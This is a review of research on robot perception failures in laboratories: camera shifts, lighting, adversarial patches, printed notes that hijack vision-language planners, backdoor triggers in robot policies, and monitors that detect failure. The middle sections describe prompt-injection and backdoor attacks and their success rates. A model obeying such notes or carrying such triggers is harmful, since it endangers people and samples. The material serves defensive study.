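Changes to the camera and to the robot's starting pose reduced performance the most. But many of the camera changes were far larger than a bump would cause. Some moved the camera 15 to 75 degrees around the scene or up to twice as far away, and the mildest kind turned it by 2 to 10 degrees. The 15.8% score therefore can't be used to predict how a robot would perform after someone knocks the camera's tripod.

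The wrist camera helped because it travels with the gripper and keeps a close view of the object. When Fei and colleagues replaced the external view with black frames, three policies with wrist cameras still completed between 43% and 67% of tasks. This benefit depends on the camera keeping its position on the gripper. *RoboLab* (2026), another simulated benchmark, found that successful runs mostly had the wrist camera close to its normal pose, while the external camera could be further from its own. A loose wrist-camera bracket may therefore do more harm than a shifted tripod under the external camera.

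Newer models do better but show the same pattern. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six released models on the LIBERO-Plus scenes. "Industrial" refers to the companies that released some of the models, and the tasks are the same simulated household ones. The models succeeded in 96.5% to 98.1% of unchanged tasks. Their average success rate was 58.3% under camera changes, 60.4% under changes to the robot and 95.4% under changed lighting. Only three of the six runs followed the original procedures closely enough for strict comparison, but those three averaged 59.9% under camera changes, so the less certain runs don't explain the drop.

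The scores on unchanged tasks were no guide to choosing a model. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the highest of them, 98.1%, and the lowest score under camera changes, 40.2%. (Its run is among the less certain ones.)

Smaller shifts, of the size an accident might cause, appear in a test by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa-Shift*. They used one model, GR00T N1.5, on four simulated household tasks, including rinsing a sink and stacking bowls. Each changed run had a matching run with the same objects, starting state and random numbers. The model succeeded in 73.8% of unchanged runs. The table gives the percentage points it lost at three sizes of change:

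| What changed | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| External camera turned by up to 2°, 6° or 10° | 0.0 | 18.8 | 13.8 |
| Robot base typically off by 2, 5 or 10 cm, and slightly turned | 7.5 | 15.0 | 26.3 |
| Light at 80%, 60% or 40% of normal | 1.2 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Increasing blur in the camera images | 18.8 | 51.3 | 73.8 |

The lack of a net change in success after a 2-degree camera turn does not contradict the well-plate example, because the model still had an unchanged wrist view and a sink is a much bigger target than a well. The model also showed some sensitivity to the turn. Of the 80 matched runs, four changed from success to failure and four from failure to success, so the changes cancelled out.

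The stage at which a run fails also matters, because in a laboratory a robot that opens a vial and then misses the next step does more harm than one that never picks it up. With the strongest blur, every previously successful run failed before the first milestone. With the camera turned by up to 6 degrees, only 19% of such failures came that early, and the rest came after the robot had done part of the task.

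Labimus, the simulated chemistry bench, is the only one of these benchmarks with laboratory tasks. Wu and colleagues tested how well π₀ opened a balance door when the colour, strength and direction of the light changed, and when the bench and wall had different surfaces:

| Condition | Success in 150 attempts |
|---|---|
| Default lighting and textures | 47.3% |
| Changed lighting | 41.3% |
| Changed textures | 46.7% |
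| Both | 40.0% |

The drop of 7.3 points with both changes is hard to distinguish from chance, since three batches under default conditions scored 38%, 48% and 56%. The policy already failed about half the time under those conditions, which limited how far its score could fall. The default conditions also included layouts that differed from the training scenes, so the scores don't show how much rearranging the bench reduced success. Wu and colleagues did not test a moved camera, and they ran the lighting and texture tests only on the door.

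### Objects that look unfamiliar

In *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?*, Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi (2025) photographed ten real tools and ten 3D-printed plastic objects from above and asked eight VLMs to describe each one. The score they found most sensitive, CIDEr, rises as a description shares more distinctive wording with a human one. The best model's CIDEr score fell from 1.43 on the real tools to 0.60 on the printed objects. One model described a plastic wing nut as a chocolate with a light brown filling, and another mistook a plastic bolt for a firearm.

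The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of material as well as its design suggests. Only three printed objects (an adjustable wrench, a hammer and a screwdriver) have a real counterpart in the other set. The other printed objects include nuts and bolts, which may be harder to recognise from above than pliers. Scores also varied widely between objects, and a simpler measure of word overlap was higher on the printed set for four of the eight models.

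Even so, the errors matter for laboratories because many print their own racks and holders. Tavella and colleagues list "cast iron skillet" among the successful answers, although the only pan in the test was plastic. A robot that made the same mistake with a plastic beaker could put it on a hotplate. None of the test objects was labware, so the study can't give an error rate for a new brand of vial or pipette tip.

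### How far the results apply to wet work

Apart from the 3D-printing study, all of these results come from simulation, and only Labimus goes beyond household tasks. The tests don't score the level, colour or clarity of a liquid. They also don't add foam or unexpected solids, so the effect of unfamiliar chemistry remains unmeasured.

The finding about cameras should carry over to laboratories because it follows from geometry. Turning a camera shifts a vial in the image just as it shifts a bowl. The losses could well be larger in a laboratory, where samples may be only a few millimetres apart.

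The finding that lighting does little harm is much less safe to apply to laboratories. It may hold for gripping an opaque rack or opening a door, but a new lamp changes the visual cues a camera uses to read a clear liquid. Lighting was also one suspected cause of AEGIS's drift between sessions. It is therefore one of the first things to test for a monitor that reads liquids.

### Training on more varied scenes

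Developers can train a model on scenes that contain the variation they expect. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful simulated runs with varied scenes and used them to retrain a version of OpenVLA-OFT. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under changed cameras, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% under changed starting poses. The same software produced the training and test scenes, so the camera result shows that the model can handle the kinds of variation it was trained on, but not how it would perform on a real bench.

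Performance can drop quickly when conditions fall outside the range used in training. In *What to Ignore, What to React*, Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation with the camera rotated by 0 to 20 degrees. The policy succeeded in about 71% of runs within that range, but in only 27.9% at 24 degrees and 20.6% at 28 degrees.

The paper's own method adds pairs of images to the training. The training penalises the policy for acting differently when the two images differ only in background or irrelevant objects, and rewards it for acting differently when the target object has moved. In the camera experiment, the pairs meant to produce the same action showed one scene from two viewpoints, and success rose to 38.3% at 24 degrees and 32.9% at 28 degrees. In a separate test with unfamiliar lighting, the method raised success from 28.5% to 51.7%, although the paired images had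 not varied the lighting. This gain is useful, but the robot still failed in nearly half the runs.

Some policies are designed to let the camera's position change. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) reports one whose success rate fell by at most 1.3 percentage points when the camera moved up to 90 degrees around a simulated scene, while a standard policy, π₀.₅, fell from 48.9% to 30.1%. But the adjustable policy succeeded only about 53% of the time at both the familiar position and the largest offsets, which makes it far too unreliable to handle samples unattended.

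For laboratories, the larger obstacle is the limited range of things simulators can vary. They can easily produce a thousand lamps and bench surfaces, but LabVLA's training software, for example, represents a liquid as a coloured shape, so more scenes of that kind won't teach a model how foam clings to glass.

### Collecting data at the site

Photographs and demonstrations from the actual bench show its glassware, reflections and liquids. Liu and colleagues' bubble classifier did far worse when it was trained only on generated images, which is some evidence that data from the bench are valuable.

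A model trained on site data can also depend too heavily on the conditions of a single day. Li and colleagues report that teams usually record 50 to 100 demonstrations with one camera position and one base position, so the policy memorises both. A better dataset would cover several days, morning and afternoon light, and more than one batch of vials. It would also help to remount the camera between sessions so that the training data includes small differences in its position.

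This takes a long time for robot movements. If a demonstration takes two minutes, 50 of them take under two hours, but repeating the set for ten camera positions takes nearly 17 hours for each task. Photographs for a monitor take much less time, and staff can collect examples of new colours and precipitates as they appear. Staff still have to label the photographs and retest the model after each retraining.

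### Markers and recalibration at the start of a run

A position marker is a printed pattern of known size, fixed to something that should not move. Before a run, software finds the marker's corners and compares their positions with the stored ones. In an image with 0.2 mm per pixel, the 2-degree tilt from the earlier example moves the marker by about 87 pixels. A 5-pixel limit would catch a 1 mm shift. The limit has to suit the task, since a 1 mm shift is harmless when the camera checks for a missing plate but may be too much when it guides a pipette tip.

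Several markers are better than one because they help show what has moved. If the markers on the bench and on the instruments all shift together, the camera has probably moved. If only the balance's marker shifts, someone has moved the balance. A marker on the robot's base helps detect when the robot has parked in the wrong place.

The best measured evidence for recalibration comes from Li and colleagues' WACO system, which uses the arm itself instead of a printed marker. The joint sensors give the position of every part of the arm relative to the base. Software fits a model of the arm to one image from a depth camera, which gives the camera's position relative to the base. This fit alone can't show whether the camera or the robot has moved, because both can produce the same view of the arm. So the software also matches the scene to a stored picture of the empty workspace, which shows how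 far the camera has moved relative to the room. Any remaining change in the camera's position relative to the base must come from the robot moving.

WACO then redraws the external camera's image as it would have looked from the camera's old position and converts the robot's movements to match. The policy also gets extra training on images with the gaps that redrawing leaves. Averaged over the shifted tests, success rose by 13.2 percentage points in simulation and by 36.7 points in four tasks on a real UR5e arm. On the real arm, WACO achieved 87% of the improvement that perfect knowledge of the shifts would have given. Because WACO improved success on real hardware, the evidence for it is stronger than for remedies tested only in simulation, though that improvement includes the effect of the extra training.

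WACO would need changes for laboratory use. It treats estimated shifts below 5 mm and 0.5 degrees as noise, but 5 mm is more than half the distance between neighboring well centers on a 96-well plate. It also relies on depth readings, which glass can make wrong. When its estimate is impossible, such as one that puts the base more than 2 cm above the floor, it discards the correction and lets the run continue. A laboratory robot should instead stop and alert someone.

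WACO makes its estimate once, at the start, so detecting a camera bump during the run requires monitoring throughout. But a simulated test suggests that the start is the most valuable time to check. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) reports that the X-VLA policy succeeded in 68.2% of runs with the original camera position, in 51.7% when a mild camera shift came partway through, and in 36.0% when the same shift came before the start. The later shift probably did less harm because the policy had already done some of the work before the camera moved.

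### Fixing the light and the camera

The other approach is to keep the conditions constant. A laboratory can block daylight, run the lamps at a fixed brightness, lock the camera's exposure and bolt the camera to the same frame as the plate holder. If someone knocks the frame, the camera and the plate move together, so the calibration between them still holds.

The slide loader ASHE, which used a blue lamp, and the bubble classifier, which used a black backdrop, both performed well in these controlled scenes. Neither team compared the same software with and without the lamp or backdrop, so we can't tell from their results how much either contributed to accuracy.

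The main reason to control laboratory conditions is to reduce the number of combinations a model has to handle. Suppose a bench has 4 lighting conditions, 5 likely camera positions, 6 types of vial and 10 kinds of liquid. That makes 1,200 combinations, and testing each one 20 times would take 24,000 runs. Using one lamp setting and one camera position reduces this to 60 combinations and 1,200 runs.

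Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT generally did worse under two simultaneous changes than the separate effects predicted, so laboratories can't avoid most of that work by testing each factor separately. A lamp and a rigid bracket reduce the number of factors to test by keeping the lighting and camera position constant, and their cost doesn't grow with the number of tasks.

The objects and the chemistry are harder to control. A laboratory can use one brand of vial and treat a change of supplier as a change to the robot, taking new measurements and testing again before unattended use. But it can't standardise the liquids when the experiment is meant to make new ones. A mobile robot that serves a dozen benches also can't take an enclosure with it, although each bench can have its own markers and lamp.

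An enclosure introduces its own failures. Warm solvents can fog the window, and lamps fade with age. A model trained only on images from inside the enclosure may perform poorly if someone leaves the door open and lets in daylight. A white patch in the camera's view shows when a lamp is fading, and a door switch can delay the next reading until the door is shut.

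## Deliberate interference with what the robot sees

An adversarial input is an image or scene that someone has chosen because it makes a model fail. It may look like an ordinary accident, such as a sheet of paper left on the bench. Suppose one of every 100 sheets that might end up beside a vial makes a robot fail. A sheet left there by chance then causes a failure about 1% of the time, but someone who knows which sheet to use can cause one almost every time. A high success rate in randomly varied scenes therefore offers little protection against deliberate interference.

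Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, measured this difference on LIBERO's simulated household tasks. They put a 25 cm square sheet under an object the robot had to handle. The sheet carried either random colours or a pattern designed to disrupt the robot. They used only the FastWAM policy to design the pattern, then tried it on four others as well. The table gives average success rates:

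| Policy | No sheet | Random sheet | Designed sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 35.3% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 41.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 41.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 49.3% |
| π₀ | 93.0% | 76.3% | 24.3% |

π₀ lost about 17 percentage points with the random sheet and about 69 with the designed one. Most paper left on a bench is plainer than a sheet of random colours, so the difference between accidental and deliberate interference may be even larger.

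### Who could interfere, and through what

An attacker might be a disgruntled employee, a competitor or a visitor playing a prank. What they can change depends on whether they can reach the bench, the network or the model:

| What someone changes | Who could do it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Objects or printed text in view | Anyone who can reach the bench | The arm misses its target, or a VLM follows the text |
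| A bottle's label or barcode | Staff, visitors or a supplier | The robot uses the wrong reagent |
| A position marker | Anyone who can reach the bench | The software shifts every movement |
| The camera feed | Someone with access to the network or camera | Old or altered images hide a fault |
| Training images or demonstrations | Anyone who contributes data | The model learns a hidden trigger |
| A downloaded model | Its publisher, or someone who replaces the file | The model arrives with a hidden trigger |

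Interference can also bypass the camera, in which case protecting the camera does not help. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) distinguishes a printed notice that a robot reads in its surroundings from a tampered task queue, which changes the instruction before the robot receives it.

### Printed patterns

The clearest result on a physical robot comes from Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. They fixed a printed 18 cm square in the workspace, facing the overhead camera of an arm controlled by the VLA model OpenVLA. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% for putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% for moving a toy from one bowl to another. Each figure comes from 50 attempts.

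The physical test did not include a harmless sheet of the same size, so some of the loss may come from having an unfamiliar object in view. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the random sheet produced between about an eighth and just over half of the designed sheet's effect, depending on the policy. Even if half of the loss on the real arm came from the sheet being unfamiliar, the effect of the pattern itself would still be serious.

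Keeping the name of the laboratory's model secret is a weak defence. Wang and colleagues' attacker needs some information from inside the model and a view of the start of the task, but other attacks need less. Liu and colleagues designed their sheet on FastWAM, and it also worked on policies they had not used in designing it. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch that raised failure rates in simulation and was made without prior knowledge of the model's architecture.

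The designed sheet's effect depends heavily on where it lies. With the sheet elsewhere on the table, π₀ still succeeded in 50% to 77% of runs. In tasks with two objects, the researchers moved the sheet under the second one, and only 10 of 300 runs succeeded. In 87% of the failures, the robot had already handled the first object correctly. A laboratory robot that failed this way might open a reagent bottle but not close it.

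An 18 cm square sheet covers about three times the area of a 96-well plate, and a 25 cm one nearly six times, so staff who keep the bench clear would probably notice either. But they can't rely on an attack looking strange. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes patches designed to look like natural images while steering the robot towards an action the attacker has chosen.

### Text taken as an instruction

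A VLM reads text in an image as well as recognising objects, and may treat a note on the bench as part of its task. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attack requires only words that a person could also read, not a special pattern.

In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested whether a printed note could change a robot's plan. They showed three vision-language models (VLMs) photographs of a real robot workspace with a note on the table, and each model had to plan how to sort plastic fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. No robot carried out the plans. The plan matched what the note's writer wanted in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A note wishing the reader a nice day had no such effect on any of the models.

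Those averages cover 20 notes, and an attacker would use the most effective one. Notes worded like ordinary signs never worked, while those worded to sound authoritative, such as fake system or safety messages, succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. The most effective note succeeded in an average of 80% of trials across all three models. These models are old by late 2026, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

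Clearer instructions from the operator didn't help. Gemini followed the notes most often, in 41.2% of trials, when the command spelled out the full sorting rule. Some notes worked only with such commands, because they replaced the stated rule with another. Laboratory protocols contain many explicit rules, so it is worth testing whether the same thing happens with real protocols.

Samarakoon and colleagues say Qwen's rate was low mainly because it overlooked the notes, and they warn that a more noticeable note might work better. Overlooking the notes seems to be only part of the explanation, because by their count Qwen mentioned the note and rejected it in about a fifth of the failed attacks.

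The evidence from moving machines comes from vehicles. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues used signs to mislead VLMs that guide drones and cars. In one simulation without a sign, a drone always chose a clear roof over one covered in debris. When a sign on the debris-covered roof declared it safe, the drone went there in 92% of runs. On a real robotic vehicle, the attack had a success rate of at least 87%. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked in a driving test, so a model may follow a sign that people nearby don't understand.

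### Triggers hidden in training

A backdoor is a hidden response that a model learns in training. The model works normally until a particular trigger appears, then does something the attacker chose. *StepTrigger* (2026) points out that standard validation may therefore miss a backdoor. Even a thousand successful test runs without the trigger do not show what the model will do when it appears.

The trigger can be an everyday object. In simulated tests in *BadVLA* (2025), objects such as mugs made the arm take detours that led to failure or unintended actions. *FlowHijack* (2026) uses the state of a scene as the trigger, such as an upside-down cup or an open drawer, and shows the effect in simulation and on a real Franka arm. In a laboratory, the trigger might be an open centrifuge lid. A trigger this common could also occur by chance, when nobody present knows about it.

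*AttackVLA* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes the robot carry out a long sequence of movements chosen in advance, again in simulation and on physical robots. Its trigger combines an object in view with a phrase in the instruction. Building every instruction from fixed templates would make that phrase harder to insert, but wouldn't stop a purely visual trigger.

### What household robots can and cannot tell a laboratory

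None of these experiments used a laboratory robot, and this research includes no reported attack on a working laboratory, but that is weak evidence that laboratories are safe. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) calls the work on signs the first academic study of its kind, so researchers have had little time to test similar attacks in laboratories. Attacks could also go unreported, because staff who found two swapped labels would probably assume that a colleague had made a mistake.

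Laboratory systems such as RoboChemist and LabVLA use the same kinds of model as the robots in these tests, and LabVLA's backbone is a smaller relative of the Qwen model that Samarakoon and colleagues tested. There is no reason to expect laboratory training or a laboratory setting to make these systems immune, so it is reasonable to assume they are vulnerable until someone has tested them. A liquid handler that runs a fixed program without a camera is not exposed to visual attacks.

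The percentages don't transfer to laboratories. As with accidental shifts, a laboratory's finer tolerances could make the losses larger, but laboratories can also restrict who reaches the bench and what lies on it. The tests also did not examine whether a printed pattern can change a reading of turbidity or liquid level.

Most of the patch experiments measured whether the robot failed its task, and a failure such as a dropped vial is easy to notice. A misleading note can instead make the robot move smoothly to the wrong place and, for example, put a sample in the wrong rack. Setty and colleagues warn that silent failures like this can compound from one experiment to the next. People could also be at risk if the misled model is used for safety. *Chemist Eye* (2025), for example, uses a VLM to monitor safety and guide robots' decisions in self-driving laboratories.

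### Protecting the bench and the camera feed

Restricting access to the bench is the simplest defence against objects, notes and moved markers. Burbano and colleagues argue that accepting instructions only from authenticated people works in closed settings with a known group of users, but not on public streets. Most laboratories are much closer to the closed setting. Access control also reduces accidents, because fewer people can knock a camera or leave things in view. It doesn't stop an employee from interfering deliberately, and a delivered bottle can still carry a false label.

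An authenticated camera feed protects images on their way from the camera to the software. The camera uses a secret key to compute a code from each frame, its timestamp and its sequence number. The receiving computer checks the code and rejects frames that someone has altered, replaced or replayed from an earlier run. The same check catches some accidents, such as a frozen feed or two swapped cameras. But it can't detect a misleading sheet that someone puts in front of the lens, because the camera's image of the sheet is authentic.

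### Checking labels and markers

Software can compare each barcode with an inventory database that records what the container holds, where it should be and how much it should weigh. This check catches forged codes, duplicates and expired reagents. It is worth having even without sabotage because it also catches honest mistakes, which are probably far more common.

Swapped labels are harder to detect because both codes are valid. If someone exchanges the labels on two identical bottles, one with 500 mL of water and the other with 500 mL of ethanol, both codes are still in the database and appear in the expected places. A balance can tell the bottles apart whatever labels or patterns are on them, since the water weighs about 500 g and the ethanol about 395 g. Liquids of similar density would need a different test.

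Position markers help the software correct the robot's movements, but someone can misdirect the robot by moving them. If the software relies on a single marker and someone slides it 9 mm along a 96-well plate, the distance between neighboring wells, every transfer shifts by one well. With three markers at known distances from one another, moving one changes two of the distances, and the software can detect this and stop the run. Moving all three together would still look like a bumped camera, so it is better to engrave the markers on the frame than to stick them to the bench.

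### Keeping text and patterns from controlling the robot

Samarakoon and colleagues also tested three defences against printed notes. The table gives the share of attacks that still succeeded:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Tell the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Have the same model check the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
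| Cover all text in the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A warning in the prompt is easy to add but unreliable. GPT-4o still followed two of the notes whenever the command included the full sorting rule. Covering the text worked best, but the notes were flat, printed and always in the same place, which made them easy for the software to find. Curved labels or handwriting may be harder to find.

Covering text would also hide labels and instrument displays that the system needs. An ordinary barcode reader can read the labels instead, and software can crop the image to the display and accept only a number within the instrument's range. The VLM then receives the image with the text covered.

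The more important rule is that text in an image must never become a command. The protocol should supply the reagent, volume and destination, and the VLM should only choose from fixed answers such as "rack in place", "rack out of place" and "can't tell". A note could still cause a wrong answer, but it couldn't add a step or change a volume. The rule also limits the harm when a model misreads an ordinary label. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, similarly puts checks between the AI's plan and the equipment, so safety doesn't depend on the plan being right.

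Printed patterns need a different defence because they contain no text to cover. Simple image processing barely helps. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, the average failure rate under attack was 81.0% without a defence, 79.2% with compressed images and 80.2% with blurred ones.

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee for patches up to a set size. Its software runs the policy repeatedly with different parts of the image covered, and at least one cover hides the whole patch, wherever it is. The software certifies an action only if the action stays nearly the same whichever additional part is covered. A certified action is therefore close to one the policy would choose with the patch hidden. The method can also help with accidents, such as a small splash on the lens.

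The repeated runs take time. With nine covers, certifying one action takes at least 11 runs of the policy, and a failed attempt takes up to 91. The guarantee also doesn't mean that the action is correct, because the policy might choose the wrong beaker even when there is no patch. When no action passes, CertVLA returns its best candidate, marked as uncertified, and a laboratory robot should then stop.

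### Verifying models and training data

A laboratory should download models from a known publisher and compare each file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the published one. Repeating the check before each run reveals later changes, including accidental ones such as a damaged file or the wrong version. A matching checksum shows only that the file is the one the publisher released, so the check can't detect a backdoor that came from the publisher's training data.

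For its own training data, the laboratory can record who added each demonstration and have a second person review it. The review also catches bad labels and clumsy demonstrations, but a poisoned example with an ordinary mug in the background may look harmless. Neither the checksum nor the review can rule out a backdoor, so limits on the arm's speed, force and reach have to work whatever commands the model outputs.

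## Detecting unreliable perception and handing over control

An unattended robot needs to detect when its learned policy has become unreliable, early enough for something else to take over. Most detectors calculate a score many times a second and trigger a response when it exceeds a threshold. The main choices are what to measure, where to set the threshold, and what the robot should do after an alarm.

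### Why a model's own confidence is a poor alarm

Some VLA models choose each movement from a list of options and assign a probability to every option. OpenVLA does this separately for seven parts of a movement, one of which opens or closes the gripper. The average probability of the chosen options is an easy measure of confidence, but it can hide uncertainty about one important part. For example, if the model assigns 95% to six of its choices and only 50% to closing the gripper, the average is still 89%.

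A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the actual success rate. For example, the robot should succeed in 80% of the runs with a score of 80%. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) tested the averaged probabilities as a confidence score on simulated household tasks. OpenVLA's calibration improved until about halfway through a task, then levelled off or got worse. The probabilities describe the next movement rather than the outcome of the task, so the model may still assign a high probability to its next movement after the robot has knocked over a bottle that it can't pick up again.

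Averaging OpenVLA's confidence score over 20 rewordings of the instruction reduced its calibration error by up to about 40%. The averaged score is still based on the probabilities of single movements.

Many newer policies, including LabVLA, generate movements from random noise and give no probabilities. Software can generate several movements for the same image and measure how much they vary. High variation doesn't necessarily indicate a mistake, because a policy that has learned to pass a beaker on either side will produce very different movements that are all good. A policy can also repeat a memorised movement with little variation when the scene or the instruction requires a different one.

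### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, usually from different random starting values. Training pushes them towards the same answer in familiar situations, but in unfamiliar ones their answers can drift apart. The usual score is the variance of their predictions:

u = (1/K) Σ (aₖ − ā)²

Here K is the number of models, aₖ is the movement that model k predicts, and ā is the average prediction. Suppose five models predict how far the gripper should move to the right. If they predict 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1 mm, the variance is 0.004 mm². If they predict 4, 1, 6, −2 and 3 mm, the variance is 7.4 mm², and at least some of the models must be wrong.

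Training and running five large VLA models takes a lot of computation. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) reduces this by making an ensemble from one trained model, π₀.₅, with small random changes to some of its weights. Lee and Har compared the original with four altered copies, all starting from the same noise, so that any disagreement came from the weight changes. Only the original controlled the arm.

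The tests covered 6,000 simulated runs in which objects had moved or the scene or objects looked different. In one set of tasks with moved objects, a randomly chosen failed run scored higher than a successful one 96% of the time. In another set, the figure was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. On average, the method did better than the four alternatives tested, but the range shows how much a detector's performance depends on the task.

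### Distance from the training data

A detector can also measure how unfamiliar the image is, instead of using the movements. The policy's network converts each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. One simple method groups the embeddings from successful runs into clusters and measures how far a new embedding is from the nearest cluster.

Random network distillation scores how unfamiliar an observation is by the difference between the outputs of two small networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second is trained to reproduce the first one's output on observations from successful runs. The outputs differ more on unfamiliar observations because the second network wasn't trained on them.

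These methods measure novelty rather than danger. A new bench mat may change the embedding a lot without affecting the task, while a vial that has moved 5 mm may hardly change it. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which the clustering method flagged 76% of successful runs. In one of Lee and Har's tests, the clustering method did worse than guessing because failed runs usually had lower novelty scores than successful ones.

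Recorded failures can help detect new ones, but mostly on familiar tasks. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) scored each step by whether its embedding lay closer to failed or to successful training runs. They counted a failure as caught only if the alarm came no later than the mistake. Averaged over false-alarm rates up to 40%, one such distance-based method caught 71% of failures on familiar tasks and 16% on tasks that needed a new skill.

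### Setting the threshold by conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from the scores of successful runs. Suppose a laboratory records 99 successful runs that it didn't use for training and notes the highest score in each. For a false-alarm limit of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest of these 99 scores.

In general, with n runs and a limit α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

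k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

In the example, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95. The rule works because the next successful run, if it comes from the same conditions, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked by score with the other 99. It causes a false alarm only if it takes one of the top five places, and the probability of that is 5% whatever the distribution of the scores.

The formula also sets a minimum number of successful runs, which is 19 for a 5% limit. With 19 runs, k is 19, so the threshold is the highest recorded score. With 18 runs, k is still 19, so no recorded score is high enough to serve as the threshold.

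The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures. A detector that ignored the camera and raised an alarm at random in 5% of runs would meet the limit while missing 95% of failures. To set a limit on missed failures, a laboratory also needs recordings of failures.

The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the laboratory might have collected. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) reports that many detectors missed their target even though the average met it. A threshold calibrated on 99 runs will usually have a true false-alarm rate between about 2% and 10%.

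The assumption most likely to fail is that new runs resemble the calibration runs. If a replacement lamp raises every score, many good runs may cross the threshold, and the 5% limit no longer applies. Recalibrating with newly recorded successful runs after each such change restores the limit.

### SAFE-CHEM: switching to a rule-based controller

SAFE-CHEM, a system from August 2026, applies ensemble disagreement to chemistry tasks. It uses up to 15 policies trained by imitation to lift a vial, pick up and place glassware, and insert a vial into a rack. In simulation, the starting and target positions varied within a 20 cm square, and each setting was tested in three batches of 100 attempts.

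To set the threshold, they ran the ensemble without any intervention and recorded the variance of its predictions in successful runs. They fitted a smooth curve to these values and tried thresholds at the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles. Unlike a conformal threshold, a threshold chosen this way gives no guarantee about how many successful runs will trigger an alarm.

Some actions, such as grasping, are uncertain even when they go well, so a switch is triggered only when more than two components of the movement exceed the threshold in 8 of the last 9 or 10 readings. With this rule, a score that combines precision and recall was between 0.87 and 0.91 for the three tasks. When one high reading was enough to trigger a switch, the score was 0.67, the same as a detector would get by flagging every run if half of them failed.

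After an alarm, a rule-based fallback controller takes over. It divides the task into phases with fixed conditions for starting and ending each one. It is slower than the learned policies but doesn't depend on their predictions. The table gives the success rates, using the best ensemble size and threshold for each task:

| Task | One policy | Ensemble | Ensemble with switching |
|---|---|---|---|
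| Lift a vial | 75.7% | 93.0% | 99.3% |
| Pick up and place | 67.7% | 83.0% | 98.3% |
| Insert into a rack | 21.3% | 55.0% | 68.0% |

Much of the improvement came from the ensemble alone, without any switching. More policies did not always help, though. Without switching, the success rate for insertion fell from 55% with 10 policies to 42% with 15. The developers suspect that the larger ensemble made smaller movements and ran out of time.

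The results don't include the fallback controller working alone, so it is hard to tell how much switching helps. Insertion worked best with the strictest threshold, which hands over control most often. If the fallback controller's simple rules could insert the vial 90% of the time on their own, a laboratory would do better to use them from the start.

Switching also did not make insertion safer. The developers counted a safety failure whenever the robot dropped an object or tilted it more than 45 degrees. A single policy had safety failures in 62.3% of insertion attempts. An ensemble lowered the rate to as little as 21.0% without switching, and to between 22.7% and 34.7% with switching, depending on the settings. The rack supports only the lower half of the vial, so a vial released at an angle usually toppled, and the fallback controller couldn't undo that. In the lifting task, the switch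 sometimes came at a bad moment and the fallback controller tipped the object.

SAFE-CHEM's policies received the objects' positions from the simulator, not images. This is the largest gap for a camera-guided laboratory, because it leaves untested whether an ensemble disagrees when a camera misjudges a glass vial. In the physical test, the ensemble still ran inside the simulator and sent joint targets over a network to a real Franka arm. SAFE-CHEM describes the transfer as successful but gives no success rate. The test shows that a real arm can follow the movements, but not that the system can respond when a real vial is in the wrong place.

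### FAIL-Detect and FIPER: alarms from images

FAIL-Detect and FIPER both use camera images and learn only from successful runs. Training without failures suits laboratories, where staged failures break glass and can't cover everything that might go wrong.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which can use several kinds of score. The best one comes from a network that learns to turn observations from successful demonstrations into random noise of a standard size. The score is the squared size of the network's output, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar observations.

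FAIL-Detect's threshold changes during the run because a score that is normal during a grasp may be suspicious while the arm carries the object. The software averages the score curves from some of the successful calibration runs, then uses the rest to calculate how far a successful run normally rises above that average. The threshold was set to limit false alarms to 5%.

In simulation, the team raised an external camera by 10 cm partway through a run to imitate a bump. They also used a real two-armed robot to fold a towel and clean up a spill. In some runs they pulled the towel away, crumpled it beforehand or replaced it with one of a new colour. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs left unflagged, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures use whichever score worked best in each setting, which a laboratory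 wouldn't know in advance.

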